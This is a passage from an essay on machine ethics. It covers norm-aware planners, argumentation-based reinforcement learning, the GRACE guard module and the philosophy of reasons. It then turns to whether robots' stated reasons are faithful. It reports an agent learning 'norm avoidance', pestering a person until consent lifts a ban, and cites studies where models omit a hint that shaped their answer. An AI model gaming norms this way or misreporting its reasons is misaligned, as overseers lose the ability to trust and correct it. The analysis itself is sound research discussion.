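The reasons in these planners are mostly about what is physically possible and what achieves the goal. Sridharan leaves social norms to future work. A designer could add a rule, in the same form as the one about stacked blocks, that makes it "impossible" to tell someone, B, a secret without the owner's consent. The planner would then never include that action, but it might still include showing B the record on a screen, unless the designer had described this as a way of telling. Forbidding any outcome in which B learns the secret would cover more cases, but the robot would need rules for everything from which B could work it out.

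Argument schemes can bring values into the choice of plan. A scheme is a template for a common type of argument, with a list of critical questions that can challenge it. In the scheme for practical reasoning associated with Atkinson and Bench-Capon, an argument for an action states the current circumstances, the action, the circumstances that would result, the goal this achieves and the value it promotes. For example, the robot should make tea because B is thirsty and would then have a drink, which promotes her comfort. Someone can ask whether B really is thirsty, whether the robot can make tea safely, or whether juice would do as well. Each question corresponds to a possible attack on the argument, so a program can use structured argumentation to compare plans.

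Norms can also change after the robot has learned its plans. Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026), in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*, give the example of Karli, who forbids an agent to share her medical records. She later marries and allows it to tell her husband about her prescriptions, and after having children she tells it to share her health conditions with them. Their solution is to make permission a precondition of the plan. Before it shares anything, the agent works out from everything Karli has said whether she would now allow it. It settles conflicts as follows:

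- A later permission that falls within an earlier prohibition creates an exception to it.
- A later prohibition that covers everything an earlier permission allowed cancels that permission.
- A prohibition that covers only part of what a permission allows takes priority for that part, whichever came first.

If Karli has said nothing relevant, the designer chooses whether the agent assumes permission or prohibition. Prohibition is the better default for private information, and permission is better for harmless acts such as walking.

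The researchers prove that the agent can't conclude that an act is both permissible and impermissible. But it can still misinterpret people. If Karli repeats "do not share my medical records" as a reminder, the agent treats the repetition as a new rule, which cancels the permissions for her husband and children.

Olson and colleagues tested the method in a dialogue agent called SocialBot, which replied correctly in all 1,536 synthetic conversations, covering every combination of conflicts, preferences and queries in their design. In one conversation, Plato likes juice and soda. He tells the agent not to share his preferences about drinks with Socrates, then permits it to share his preferences about juice. Socrates asks what Plato likes, and the correct answer is "I can't say." The prohibition covers all drinks but only one listener, while the permission covers one drink and any listener.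 Neither contains the other, so the prohibition takes precedence where they overlap. The perfect score shows that the agent follows the rules, but the rules may not capture what people mean, since Plato might well have meant the permission as an exception.

The test also covered only one kind of action, sharing a preference, and the method considers only one person's norms at a time. Norms can only allow or block a plan, so "You must share my health conditions with my children" only permits the agent to tell the children if a plan to do so comes up.

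SocialBot also shows the gap between a verdict and an action. It replies "I don't know" if it has no preference on record, but "Sorry I can't say" if it has one that it is not allowed to share, so the refusal reveals that a preference exists. A household robot that answered B this way would keep the details of the record private but reveal that the record exists.

### Rewards that depend on arguments

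Planning requires a model of what each action does, which is hard to write for a busy street. A reinforcement learner instead finds out by trial and error which actions lead to high rewards. Alcaraz's π-NoCCHIO pipeline trains such a learner and uses argumentation to determine when the learner has broken a norm. In the analogy behind the name, the learner is Pinocchio, who pursues rewards, and the argumentation program is Jiminy Cricket, his conscience.

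The test case is a simulated taxi, with norms against speeding and against stopping on the road. After each move, the program derives facts from the taxi's situation. Some follow from rules that one thing counts as another. For example, leaving a shop with an unpaid item counts as stealing, unless the person is the manager. Software representatives of the stakeholders then argue about whether each norm applies. A judge component converts the outcome into a number, which the learner receives as feedback.

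The learner keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward from taking action a in state s. In the standard method, Q-learning, it updates the estimate after every move:

```
Q(s, a)  :=  Q(s, a) + α × ( R(s, a) + γ × max Q(s′, a′) - Q(s, a) )
```

R is the immediate reward, and s′ is the state that the move leads to. The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The learning rate α determines how much the new experience changes the estimate, and γ determines how much future rewards count. Because the estimates include future rewards, a taxi can learn to avoid a street where it would later be forced to break a norm. A program that only checks each action just before it happens may fail to avoid that street.

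An earlier framework that Alcaraz helped to develop added the judges' scores to the task reward. He now considers this unsuitable for norms, because it lets the agent trade violations for better performance. Suppose speeding has an expected task reward of 10 and driving within the limit has 7. The taxi speeds if the penalty for speeding is 2, because 8 is more than 7, but not if the penalty is 5. Another predecessor of the pipeline puts compliance first. Its agent compares expected violations and uses the task reward only to break ties, so it keeps to the limit however much time speeding would save. If the stakeholders' arguments establish that the speed limit does not apply, for example because a passenger needs a hospital, neither option is a violation and the taxi can speed.

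But the exceptions create a new problem, which Alcaraz calls norm avoidance. An agent can learn to bring about the circumstances in which a norm no longer applies, instead of complying with it. If A's consent lifts the ban on telling B, a robot rewarded for answering questions might learn to pester A until A agrees. Each step would comply with the norms as written. Alcaraz argues that designers cannot rely on writing better norms, because conceptual flaws have often gone unnoticed in computer science. He proposes ways to discourage avoidance during training, and tests them in small artificial environments. These differ in, for example, whether the agent or something else defeats the norm, and whether the agent can reach the goal while fully complying.

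Finding all the exceptions by hand is laborious, so the pipeline also includes an algorithm called ARIA. It takes a norm and data about people's behaviour, extracts the circumstances in which the norm seems not to apply, and represents them as a graph of arguments. People can inspect this graph, but a common violation in the data could look like a legitimate exception.

Inspecting the arguments also reveals less here than with a planner. The arguments influence the learner only through training, so correcting one has no effect until the agent trains further.

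### A module that limits a learned agent

GRACE, short for Governor for Reason-Aligned ContainmEnt, keeps the reasons in use after training. Jahn and colleagues object to putting moral limits and the pursuit of goals into a single policy, because nobody can then check or correct the limits separately. They divide the agent into three modules:

```
permissible types  =  MoralModule(observation)
proposed action    =  DecisionModule(permissible types, observation)
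executed action    =  Guard(proposed action, permissible types, observation)
```

The moral module reasons from explicit rules. The decision-making module contains the original agent, which can be an opaque neural network, and searches for the most useful action of a permissible type. The guard blocks any proposed action that is not of a permissible type, and the decision-making module then has to search again.

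The moral module uses John Horty's account, in which a reason theory consists of facts, defaults and priorities. A default links a fact to the action it favours, and applies when the fact holds. If two applicable defaults conflict, the one with the higher priority defeats the other. GRACE stores the defaults in a general form, such as "if X is private, protect X", and fills in the details from each situation. It has no weights, so it cannot combine reasons.

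The running example is a hypothetical language-model assistant that provides therapy. It starts with the first two of these defaults:

```
δ1   X is private information         →  protect X
δ2   the patient wishes for X         →  follow the wish
δ3   harm X is foreseeable            →  report the risk    (added later)

priorities:   δ1 < δ2,   δ1 < δ3 (added later)
```

A patient writes, "I'm going to the park and will hurt myself." δ1 applies because the message contains the patient's location, but δ2 does not because the patient has not expressed a wish. The only permissible type of action is therefore to protect the location. The decision-making module can't send help without revealing where the patient is, so it does nothing. The guard checks that doing nothing reveals no private information and allows it. Every module has worked as designed, but the patient is left in danger because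 nobody stored the most important reason.

GRACE relies on a moral advisor to correct such omissions. The advisor could be a user, a committee of experts or another normative system. If the agent acts wrongly, the advisor tells it what it did, what type of action it should have taken, and the reason for taking it. Here, the assistant did nothing, but should have reported the risk because the harm was foreseeable. The moral module first checks whether reporting was among the permissible action types. It was not, so only the reason theory needs correcting. The module adds δ3 and gives it priority over every default that applied, which in this case was only δ1.

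Learning this way is efficient because one correction covers all similar cases, but the new priority may be too broad. If a patient mentions going to a bar and expecting a bad hangover, δ3 might lead the assistant to report that too, depending on how it interprets "harm". The advisor could not fix this by ranking privacy above reporting, because that would contradict the first correction. The theory would need another reason that distinguishes a hangover from self-harm.

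### When the reasons do not settle the matter

The patient later sends the same message, but adds a request not to intervene. All three defaults now apply. Reporting the risk (δ3) conflicts with protecting the location (δ1), and δ3 defeats δ1. Reporting the risk also conflicts with following the patient's wish (δ2), but the theory has no priority between δ2 and δ3. The moral module therefore allows either reporting the risk or following the wish.

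The opaque decision-making module then chooses between the two permissible options. In the example, it decides to report because this best fits its goal of providing therapy, and it proposes a phone call. The guard might reject the call if, for example, the number does not belong to an emergency service. But it would have had no grounds to reject a decision to respect the wish and leave the patient alone. An inspector can learn from the stored reasons why both options were permissible, but not why the assistant chose to call.

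Jahn and colleagues see an advantage in this arrangement because a neural network can estimate how serious the risk is and whether an intervention is likely to work. Those estimates matter, but the network's choice also determines whether a patient's wish outweighs the patient's safety, which is the kind of question the moral module was supposed to handle. A tie in the household framework leaves the robot without a verdict, whereas GRACE treats both options as permissible, so the unresolved question can go unnoticed.

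The advisor can supply the missing priority, but only after a bad choice. If the assistant follows the wish and the advisor objects, the moral module gives δ3 priority over δ2 as well. If the assistant happens to report the risk, there is no violation and so no feedback, and the priority is still missing when the next patient writes. A designer could instead have the moral module flag every unordered conflict and prompt the advisor to rank the reasons before the agent acts, at least when the stakes are high and there is time to do so.

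The guard can easily check a phone number against a list, but checking whether a sentence gives away a patient's location is harder because it requires interpreting what the sentence means. Jahn and colleagues allow the guard to use neural networks to interpret what it observes. The strength of its guarantee depends on the application, and may be only a probability. A robot's guard would often have to predict physical effects too, such as whether vacuuming the hall will wake the baby next door.

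GRACE is still at an early stage. The therapy assistant is an illustration on paper, not a robot. The researchers report two proof-of-concept implementations, one with a reinforcement learner and one with language models, and are developing a full open-source version. They plan to study how much the moral limits reduce the agent's performance, how reliably the agent respects those limits in new situations, and how well the system learns from real human advisors.

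## How do a robot's reasons differ from human reasons that rest on desires?

GRACE's therapy assistant works from facts, defaults and priorities, none of which is a desire. On the Humean view, named after the philosopher David Hume, this omission is serious because a consideration can move someone to act only in combination with a desire. Some Humeans also hold that all of a person's reasons depend on their desires. On that view, a robot without desires would have no reasons of its own, however many considerations its designer had stored.

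### Reasons that rest on desires

Hume argues in *Of the influencing motives of the will* (1739) that reason alone can never lead to an action. Reasoning can discover that one thing causes another, but the discovery matters only to someone who already cares about one of them. A merchant can add up an account to find out how much he owes, but the arithmetic doesn't give him the wish to pay. Hume therefore calls reason the slave of the passions, which for him include desires as well as emotions.

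Reason can correct a desire that rests on a mistake. Hume gives the example of wanting a fruit because he expects it to taste excellent. Once someone convinces him that it won't, he stops wanting it. But if a desire involves no mistake about what exists or how to get what one wants, Hume thinks it isn't contrary to reason, even if a person would rather see the whole world destroyed than get a scratch on their finger.

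Donald Davidson turned this into a theory of what it is to act for a reason. *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"* (Speaks, 2004) explains that a person's primary reason combines a belief with a "pro-attitude", which is a desire or any other favourable attitude, such as a sense of duty. For example, someone flips a switch because they want light and believe that flipping the switch will provide it. Davidson also holds that this combination causes the action. He needs that claim, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson*, because people often have many reasons for what they do but act on only one of them. A nephew may love his aunt and also hope to inherit her house. On Davidson's view, the reason he visited her on Sunday is whichever of these caused him to go.

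Michael Smith argued in the 1980s and 1990s that the other half of the pair has to be a desire. He relied on a difference in "direction of fit". If a belief does not match the world, the belief is wrong and ought to change, but if a desire does not match the world, the desire is merely unsatisfied. Smith described the difference in terms of dispositions. Someone who believes that the door is shut tends to lose that belief on seeing it open. Someone who wants the door shut tends to go on wanting this, and to get up and close it. His argument is then short:

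1. To have a motivating reason is, among other things, to have a goal.
2. To have a goal is to be in a state that the world must fit.
3. A state that the world must fit is a desire.
4. So every motivating reason involves a desire.

(In *Hume and the Debate on ‘Motivating Reasons’*, Constantine Sandis argues that Hume himself does not belong in this debate, because he rejected the assumption that a theory of motivation describes the reasons people act for.)

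Bernard Williams extended the view from what moves people to what reasons they have. In *Internal and external reasons* (1981), he argues that a person has a reason to do something only if it connects with their "subjective motivational set", or S, which contains ordinary desires as well as loyalties, projects, emotional reactions and habits of evaluation. The connection must not depend on a false belief. Someone who wants a gin and tonic and mistakes petrol for gin has no reason to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it, although he thinks he does. S can also change. For example, a person may lose a desire by imagining more vividly what it would be like to satisfy it.

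Williams argues mainly against external reasons, which would hold whatever a person cared about. In a story by Henry James, Owen Wingrave's family insists that he has a reason to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers, though Owen hates everything about military life. Williams replies that a reason must at least be able to explain someone's action, and that the family tradition could explain Owen's enlisting only if he came to see it as a reason and so acquired a new motive. For the family to be right, correct deliberation would have to lead him to that motive whatever he wanted at the start. But deliberation has to start from an existing motive. If one of Owen's motives would lead him to enlist, he already had an internal reason. If none would, Williams sees no way for him to reach the new motive by reasoning.

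### Reasons that are facts about the situation

Thomas Nagel rejected this view in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), which Smith groups with Kant's ethics as a theory that gives rationality the foundational role. Nagel accepted that anyone who acts intentionally has some desire to do so, but argued that the desire may follow from recognising a reason. Suppose someone has just eaten and feels slightly sick at the thought of food, but knows they will be hungry on a long train journey tomorrow. They have a reason to buy a sandwich now. If they then want to buy one, the desire is a result of recognising the reason, not the source of the reason.

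T. M. Scanlon, whose contractualism the household framework borrows, goes further. In his *Précis of what we owe to each other*, he argues that desires almost never provide reasons, and that to have a desire is partly to see something else as a reason. In his later work, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Being Realistic About Reasons*, a reason is a relation with four places:

```
R(p, x, c, a)    fact p is a reason for agent x,
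                 in circumstances c, to do a
```

Desires are not a separate part of this relation, although the circumstances may include facts about what someone likes. The New York Review of Books illustrates the view with a driver who is about to hit a pedestrian. She has a reason to turn the wheel whether or not she turns it, but that reason helps explain what she does only if she recognises it and acts on it.

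Jonathan Dancy applied the same idea to motivating reasons. He argued that it must be possible to act for a good reason, and that good reasons are features of the situation, so the reasons people act for must also be features of the situation rather than beliefs or desires. Othello is a problem for this account because the feature he acts on does not exist.

Humeans can object that any situation contains reasons for many actions. The driver could also slow down, sound the horn or admire the view, and the facts alone do not explain why she did one rather than another. Scanlon can answer that she acted as she did because she took certain facts, and not others, to be reasons. But as Williams points out, someone who takes a fact to be a reason is already disposed to act on it, and so has a suitable motive. The disagreement is then mainly about how people come to have such motives.

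A robot may lack the desires that a Humean could require of it, and it may also lack the ability to see a fact as a reason, which Scanlon could require.

### Goals in a rescue robot

Engineers have used the philosophers' vocabulary directly. A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent is a program organised around stored beliefs, goals called desires, and adopted plans called intentions. Morveli-Espinoza, Possebom and Tacla (2020), in *Argumentation-Based Agents that Explain Their Decisions*, point out that a standard BDI agent has only two stages, desire and intention, so it can say little about why it did not pursue a goal. They use a model by Cristiano Castelfranchi and Fabio Paglieri that treats desires and intentions as the same goals at different stages:

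| Stage | What the goal becomes | How it passes |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | Active (a desire) | An accepted argument supports it |
| Evaluation | Pursuable | No accepted argument rules it out |
| Deliberation | Chosen | It conflicts with no other goal, or is the most valuable |
| Checking | Executive (an intention) | The robot has a plan for it and the conditions are right |

One example is BOB, a robot that searches for injured people after a disaster. BOB has three goals in a general form: to take a person to hospital, to send a person to a shelter, and to go to a zone where someone has asked for help. BOB finds a 32-year-old man with an open fracture of the arm. Its rules are that a fracture is normally a severe injury, that a fractured arm normally isn't, and that an open fracture always is. Severe injuries activate the hospital goal, and lesser ones activate the shelter goal.

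BOB concludes that the man is severely injured and activates the hospital goal. The rule about open fractures is strict and should settle the matter, but the paper's definition of rebuttal allows two arguments with opposite conclusions to attack each other even if one ends in a strict rule. This allows a second preferred extension, in which the injury is not severe and BOB activates the shelter goal instead. Morveli-Espinoza and colleagues report only the first extension, and the records from which BOB explains itself omit the attack on the strict argument. The restriction on rebuttals in ASPIC+ would prevent that attack.

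At the evaluation stage, BOB has one record that no bed is available and another that new beds have arrived. Again there are two preferred extensions, one with a bed for the man and one without. BOB picks the one with a bed because the other would block the goal. In a person this would be wishful thinking, since beliefs should depend on the evidence and BOB is using its goal to choose which evidence to accept. A better design would have BOB contact the hospital before setting off.

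The hospital goal then passes deliberation because BOB has a stored statement that it is the most valuable, though the example doesn't show where that statement came from. BOB also has a plan, and the conditions are right, so the goal becomes an intention. Meanwhile, somebody in another zone has asked for help. The goal of going there passes evaluation but gets no further, because BOB has no argument for choosing it. The record of this failure is empty, so if the person later asks why nobody came, BOB will have no consideration to cite.

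BOB can give a fuller answer when someone asks why it did not send the man to the shelter. A partial explanation contains only the accepted arguments, while a complete one also includes the defeated arguments and the attacks. With a complete explanation, BOB can say that a fractured arm would normally have favoured the shelter, but this man's fracture was open.

### Is a stored goal a desire?

BOB's hospital goal looks like a desire by Smith's test, because it persists and disposes BOB to move the man while he is still lying in the street. But a thermostat set to 20 degrees also passes this test in a cold room, and few people would say that it wants the room to be warm. The MIT OpenCourseWare notes on Smith's theory describe a related problem. If anything that gets someone to act counts as a desire, then it is trivially true that every action involves one.

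BOB's rules also fit the Humean view less well than the name "BDI" suggests. Sinhababu defends a version of the view on which action requires a desire and a belief about means, but no other mental state, and reasoning can change a person's desires only if it starts from a desire. BOB's activation rules violate the second claim because their premises are all beliefs and their conclusion is a goal. For example, BOB moves straight from the belief that a man is severely injured to the goal of taking him to hospital.

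A Humean can reply that the rule is itself the desire, a standing disposition to help the severely injured. A follower of Scanlon can read the same rule as a judgement that an injury is a reason to help. Both readings fit the code, so inspecting it can't show which is right about BOB.

Another dispute is whether BOB needs feelings to have desires. Semler adopts a functional account, on which a desire is whatever combines with beliefs to produce action in the right way. Someone can want a marker to write on a whiteboard without feeling anything in particular. Some theories define desire in terms of pleasure, but they have difficulty explaining how pleasure can be part of a desire if it is an effect of satisfying that desire.

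BOB's goals are not full desires, even though the functional account is persuasive, because human desires do much more. Someone who wants an injured man to live may think of splinting his arm or stopping a passing car, may work out how to help him and still reach the other zone, and may care afterwards whether he recovered. BOB deliberates by fixed rules, takes the ranking of its goals as given, and in this version cannot cancel a goal or send it back to an earlier stage. A stored goal therefore plays part of the role of a desire, and calling it one is harmless as long as nobody assumes that it does everything a human desire does.

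### Does every chain of reasons end in a feeling?

The first sceptical argument about robots goes back to Hume's *Concerning Moral Sentiment* (1751), which imagines asking a man why he exercises. He replies that he wants to keep his health, and that he wants health because sickness is painful. If asked why he hates pain, he cannot give a reason. Hume concludes that the chain of reasons cannot go on for ever, so something must be desirable in itself because it agrees with human feeling.

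Pierce (2018), in *How Are Robots’ Reasons for Action Grounded?*, builds an argument about robots on a similar regress:

1. A reason for acting invites the question of why it is a reason, and the answer invites the same question again.
2. To stop this, the agent needs a justification that is immediate and does not depend on a further inference.
3. Conscious feeling can provide one. Someone in pain needs no argument to show that pain is bad.
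4. A robot without consciousness has no feelings, so nothing inside the robot can stop the regress.
5. Its reasons can therefore rest only on the conscious feelings of its programmers or users.

In BOB's case, the questions lead from the open fracture to the severity of the injury, and then to the activation rule. BOB cannot answer why severe injuries call for a hospital. The programmer might answer that she cannot bear to think of people suffering, and Pierce would expect the chain of reasons to end there.

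The last step of Pierce's argument is the weakest. Suppose the programmer felt nothing and wrote the rule because her employer told her to. Tracing the reason back would then lead to her salary, but the injured man would have just as good a claim to go to hospital. Scanlon could end the chain with the fact that the man is in pain and may lose his arm. That fact still involves a conscious feeling, but the feeling belongs to the man, who did not program BOB and does not use it in any ordinary sense. Pierce's argument seems to explain why the rule exists better than it explains why the rule is a good one.

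She thinks it would be wrong to solve the problem by creating conscious robots whose reasons rest on their own feelings, because people would effectively enslave them, or the robots might endanger people if they developed values of their own.

### Can a machine act for the right reasons?

The second argument comes from *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (Purves, Jenkins and Strawser, 2015), which raises two objections to autonomous weapons that choose their own targets. One is that moral judgement cannot be reduced to rules and so cannot be programmed. The other would apply even to a weapon that always chose correctly.

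Purves and colleagues argue that an agent must have some attitude towards a reason to act for it. On Scanlon's account, this attitude is something like a belief that the consideration counts in favour of the action. On Mark Schroeder's, the consideration has to strike the agent as salient when they think about acting. Purves and colleagues hold that a machine can have neither attitude, so it may do what a good soldier would do, but never for the same reasons.

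Purves and colleagues use two human cases to show why an agent's reasons matter. A racist soldier might kill only legitimate targets, but because he hates their race. A sociopathic soldier might follow every law of war without being able to grasp why it matters. Most people would be uneasy about sending either of them, even if their conduct were faultless. Purves and colleagues conclude that there is always a moral reason against leaving life-and-death decisions to a machine, though they accept that other considerations can outweigh it, for example if the machine makes far fewer mistakes than people do.

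The sociopath is a closer comparison than the racist, because the racist acts for a bad reason and the machine, on their view, acts for none. If the argument works, it also applies to BOB, whose choice of whom to rescue first can decide who lives. But the objection would be much easier to outweigh in BOB's case, since without BOB nobody may come to help.

Semler answers both objections. If morality does not reduce to rules, she argues, then a designer should not program the machine with a moral rulebook, but that problem has nothing to do with consciousness. To the objection that machines lack the relevant attitudes, she replies that an agent without feelings could believe that helping a stranger is right, want to do what is right, and therefore help. On her account, responding to moral reasons means picking out the morally relevant features of a situation, treating them as counting for or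 against an action, and changing the decision when those features change.

BOB does a little of each. It detects a fracture, counts it in favour of the hospital, and would decide differently if the injury were minor. But Semler also expects a moral agent to understand its reasons, which includes explaining them in its own words and applying them to similar cases. BOB cannot explain why an open fracture is dangerous, and it would not recognise severe burns as a severe injury because its rules cover only fractures. Her reply shows that a machine without consciousness might act for moral reasons, but not that BOB does.

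The machines Purves and colleagues had in mind were also narrow. They would be expert at choosing targets but unable to play chess or pass the Turing test by seeming human in conversation. Such a machine plausibly has no view about what counts in favour of an action. The claim that a robot lacks such views needs more defence if the robot can discuss its reasons, though fluent discussion does not prove that it has them.

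### Reasons why a robot behaves, and reasons for which it acts

Sandis raises a doubt that does not depend on consciousness. He begins explaining a robot's action with how it was programmed (the "structuring" cause) and what happened around it (the "triggering" cause). BOB's rule about severe injuries is a structuring cause, and the sight of the man's arm is a triggering one. Together they may fully explain why BOB picked the man up.

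As with the person who overslept, a fact can explain what BOB did without being a reason for which BOB acted. The fracture is such a reason only if BOB took it to favour going to the hospital. Sandis thinks the question matters because people are going to leave important decisions to machines, and it is important that those decisions be made for reasons.

Stored arguments make a robot's reasons more like human ones. BOB represents the fracture as the premise of an argument for a particular goal, which other arguments can defeat, whereas in a learned policy the fracture would be one influence among millions of numbers. BOB's representation has at least the structure of treating the fracture as a reason. A sceptic can reply that this structure means something only to the programmer, and that to BOB the symbol for "fracture" is no different from the symbol for "bed".

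Non-Humean accounts help the robot less than they first seem to, because they replace the need for a prior desire with a need for judgement. If reasons are facts, the man's injury can be a reason even though BOB has no desires. But Scanlon's relation needs an agent in its second place, and BOB may not be one. To act on the reason, BOB would also have to recognise it, and Purves and colleagues say machines lack that attitude.

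Another reply is to leave the question of agency open and treat the robot as if it had beliefs and desires. Someone who says that BOB wants to get the man to hospital can predict that it will look for another route if the road is blocked. Some philosophers, including Daniel Dennett, think that having beliefs and desires largely consists in behaving as such a description predicts. The as-if stance is more modest, because it doesn't claim that the description is true.

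This stance is enough for most everyday purposes, but it depends only on behaviour, so people can treat a learned policy as if it had reasons just as easily as they can BOB. Someone still has to look inside the machine to find out whether a particular consideration played any part in a choice. The stance also does not determine who is responsible for a bad choice.

### Where the questions stop

An engineer can find BOB's goals, whatever they are. The chain of questions about the hospital stops at an activation rule that a programmer entered, and any further questions are for the programmer.

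People often cannot do the same with their own desires. Hume describes calm desires, such as kindness to children and the love of life, which cause so little emotion that people know them mainly by their effects and mistake them for conclusions of reason. Williams allows that a person may not know what is in their own S. An unconscious wish may explain what someone does without giving them a reason to do it, if the action relates to the wish only symbolically.

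Experiments have shown that people readily give reasons that cannot be the real ones, which psychologists call confabulation. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes an experiment in which shoppers were asked to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When asked why, none of them mentioned the position of the stockings, and nearly all denied that it could have affected them.

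In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. They sometimes used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected. Participants didn't notice most of the swaps. They explained why they had preferred the face in front of them, and some cited details that only the rejected face had.

Both experiments involved choices with little at stake, and a person may know well why they left a job or a marriage. But Hall and Johansson later found a similar effect with moral opinions. After the researchers secretly reversed some of the statements in a questionnaire, many participants defended the opposite of what they had marked. These results suggest that a sincere and plausible answer is weak evidence of what moved the person who gives it, although they do not show that people never know their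 reasons.

A robot has this advantage over people only where its goals are written down. When a GRACE advisor's correction creates a priority, an engineer can read the priority and, if the designer kept a record, look up the case behind it. When a neural network acquires a tendency through training, the engineer can find the reward function and the training data, but the network may have learned something other than what the rewards were meant to teach.

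Finding where a robot's reasons stop doesn't make those reasons good. One of BOB's evaluation rules is that it cannot take anyone who weighs more than 80 kilos to hospital, presumably because it could not carry them. Suppose it finds a severely injured man who weighs 90 kilos. The hospital goal fails at the evaluation stage, and the shelter goal never becomes active because his injury is severe. BOB has no other goal that would help him, so it leaves him where he is. A person who reads the rules can discover this before BOB's first rescue and ask the programmer to add the goal of calling an ambulance.

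## Are the reasons a robot shows the ones that produced its action?

A person who reads BOB's rules can predict that it will leave the 90-kilo man behind, but only if BOB acts on those rules. The same condition applies when a robot explains its action afterwards. A stated reason is faithful to the degree that it produced the action. A plausible reason may be unfaithful, and the reason that did produce the action may be a bad one.

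The basic test of faithfulness is to change the stated reason, keep everything else the same, and run the choice again to see whether the action changes. A careful tester also rewords the reason without changing its meaning. If rewording changes the action just as much as changing the reason did, the action depends on the wording and not on the reason.

A choice computed from arguments passes this test. In the smoking example, the robot refuses to tell B and cites A's privacy, which has a weight of 3. If someone lowers the weight to 1, below the threshold of 2, the program no longer builds the privacy argument. Nothing then opposes the autonomy argument, so the robot tells B. Renaming "privacy" as "confidentiality" throughout the program does not change the robot's choice.

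The program passes the test because it can reach a verdict only from its stored reasons. The robot must still cite the reasons the program used, and it would fail if it cited the unused entry "A has not consented". The test also covers only the step from stored reasons to verdict, and errors can occur before or after that step.

### Where the link can break

If the robot mistakes a pen for a cigarette, its refusal to discuss A's smoking is still faithful, because the false record caused the refusal. The test cannot expose the error because it starts from the stored facts. Such errors may be common when a neural network describes the scene. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) trained six versions of a driving model that describes the road before choosing a path. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared the descriptions with camera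 images from about 20,000 scenes and rated 46% to 77% of them accurate, depending on the version. On a sample of 100 of the driving model's written traces, Gemini agreed with the majority of human annotators in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on what it was checking.

A symbol can also fail to match the thing it names. In 1990 Stevan Harnad called the general difficulty the symbol grounding problem. He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese. They could look up definitions forever without learning what any word refers to. A program that only links symbols to other symbols has the same problem.

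A robot's sensors provide part of the missing connection between symbols and what they stand for. An image detector can tie the symbol "cup" to cups fairly well, but tying "consented" to consent is much harder. Suppose the robot asks A for permission and stores "A, consented to, telling B" when its speech recogniser detects the word "yes". If A was saying yes to someone on the phone, the robot has recorded consent that A never gave. People reading the entry may not notice, because they assume that "consented" has its usual meaning. The program would make exactly the same choices if an engineer replaced the word with "G17" throughout.

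However, names can have a large effect on a language model's answers. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma-3-27B to explain a script containing a function that picks a random number. When the function's two parameters were misleadingly named "max" and "min", the model gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses. With the names "a" and "b", it did so in 1 of 30.

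A rule may omit a condition its designer had in mind. Suppose a nurse tells a robot to remind a patient whenever a dose is due, thinking only of drugs the patient still needs. The doctor then stops one of the drugs, but the robot keeps reminding the patient to take it. Its stated reason, that a dose is due, is faithful to the program but not to the nurse's intention. To find this fault, the nurse has to mark the drug as stopped and see whether the reminders stop too, because changing the stated reason would not expose it.

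Even when the verdict is right, the controller may not carry it out. *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied a simulated robot arm whose model writes a plan before the arm moves. On familiar tasks the plans were always correct, and most failures came from the movements. In one example, the plan was to pick up the soup, but the arm grasped the cream cheese. To reduce such failures, the model proposes ten sequences of movements and a simulator predicts their outcomes. The robot then executes the first sequence whose predicted outcome matches the plan, according to a vision-language model. Success reached 94% to 97% on familiar tasks, but 45% with a new background and camera angle. In GRACE, the verdict can leave several options open, and an opaque network then chooses between them.

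When a language model turns a trace into prose, it may leave out the reason that produced the action. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found a similar omission in models that write out their "thinking" before giving a visible answer. In 55.4% of the 10,506 cases where a misleading hint had influenced the answer, the thinking mentioned the hint but the answer did not. The reverse happened in only 0.5%. A model might do better if its only task were to report a formal trace, but a robot should still keep the trace next to the prose so that people can compare them.

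### Adding arguments to a learned eldercare robot

Researchers can also add arguments to a robot that has already learned how to choose. *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (Liao, Anderson and Anderson, 2018) describes a robot that assists an elderly person. It has ten yes-or-no perceptions, such as "refused medication", six possible actions and seven duties, such as minimising harm. A decision tree, learned from an ethicist's examples, scores each action on every duty. A learned principle then ranks the actions by comparing them in pairs. Each of its ten clauses lists the minimum differences in scores that make one action preferable to another. The principle agrees with all the ethicists' judgements it was learned from.

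In the worked example, the battery is full and the robot has reminded the patient to take a medication, but the patient has refused. Four actions satisfy at least one duty. Their scores differ on these four duties and are 0 on the other three:

| Action | Staying ready | Minimising harm | Doing good | Respecting autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn the patient that it will notify an overseer | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
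| Notify the overseer | 0 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Charge the battery | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Go back to waiting for a task | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Liao and colleagues translate the robot's choice to warn the patient into assumption-based argumentation. The argument for an action assumes that the action's scores are acceptable, and any clause that favors another action attacks that assumption. They prove that the robot's possible choices are exactly the actions that belong to at least one extension, so they do not measure agreement by experiment.

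The proof has a gap, however. The translation normally builds no argument for an action that satisfies no duty, on the assumption that such an action is always worse than one that does. But under the published clauses, an action that scores 0 on every duty outranks one that scores 1 for staying ready and −1 for minimising harm. The robot would choose the first action, but the translation would have no argument for it. Whether this ever happens depends on the scores the decision tree gives.

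The published numbers are also enough to run the faithfulness test on the example. The explanation for warning instead of notifying cites clause 5, but clause 3 supports the same preference, so deleting clause 5 changes nothing. Clause 7 is the only one that ranks warning above waiting, so without it the program would accept both actions.

The explanation gives the scores and clauses, but not how the decision tree arrived at a score of 1 for harm. Liao and colleagues leave the link between the principle and its training cases to future work, so a patient could learn that preventing harm outweighed her autonomy, but not which of the ethicists' judgements led to that result.

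They do let the program question its perceptions. If the sensors report that the battery is both low and fully charged, and another reading indicates a battery fault, the program rejects "fully charged". But it would accept a false reading that no other fact contradicts.

### Approximating a learned graph with decision trees

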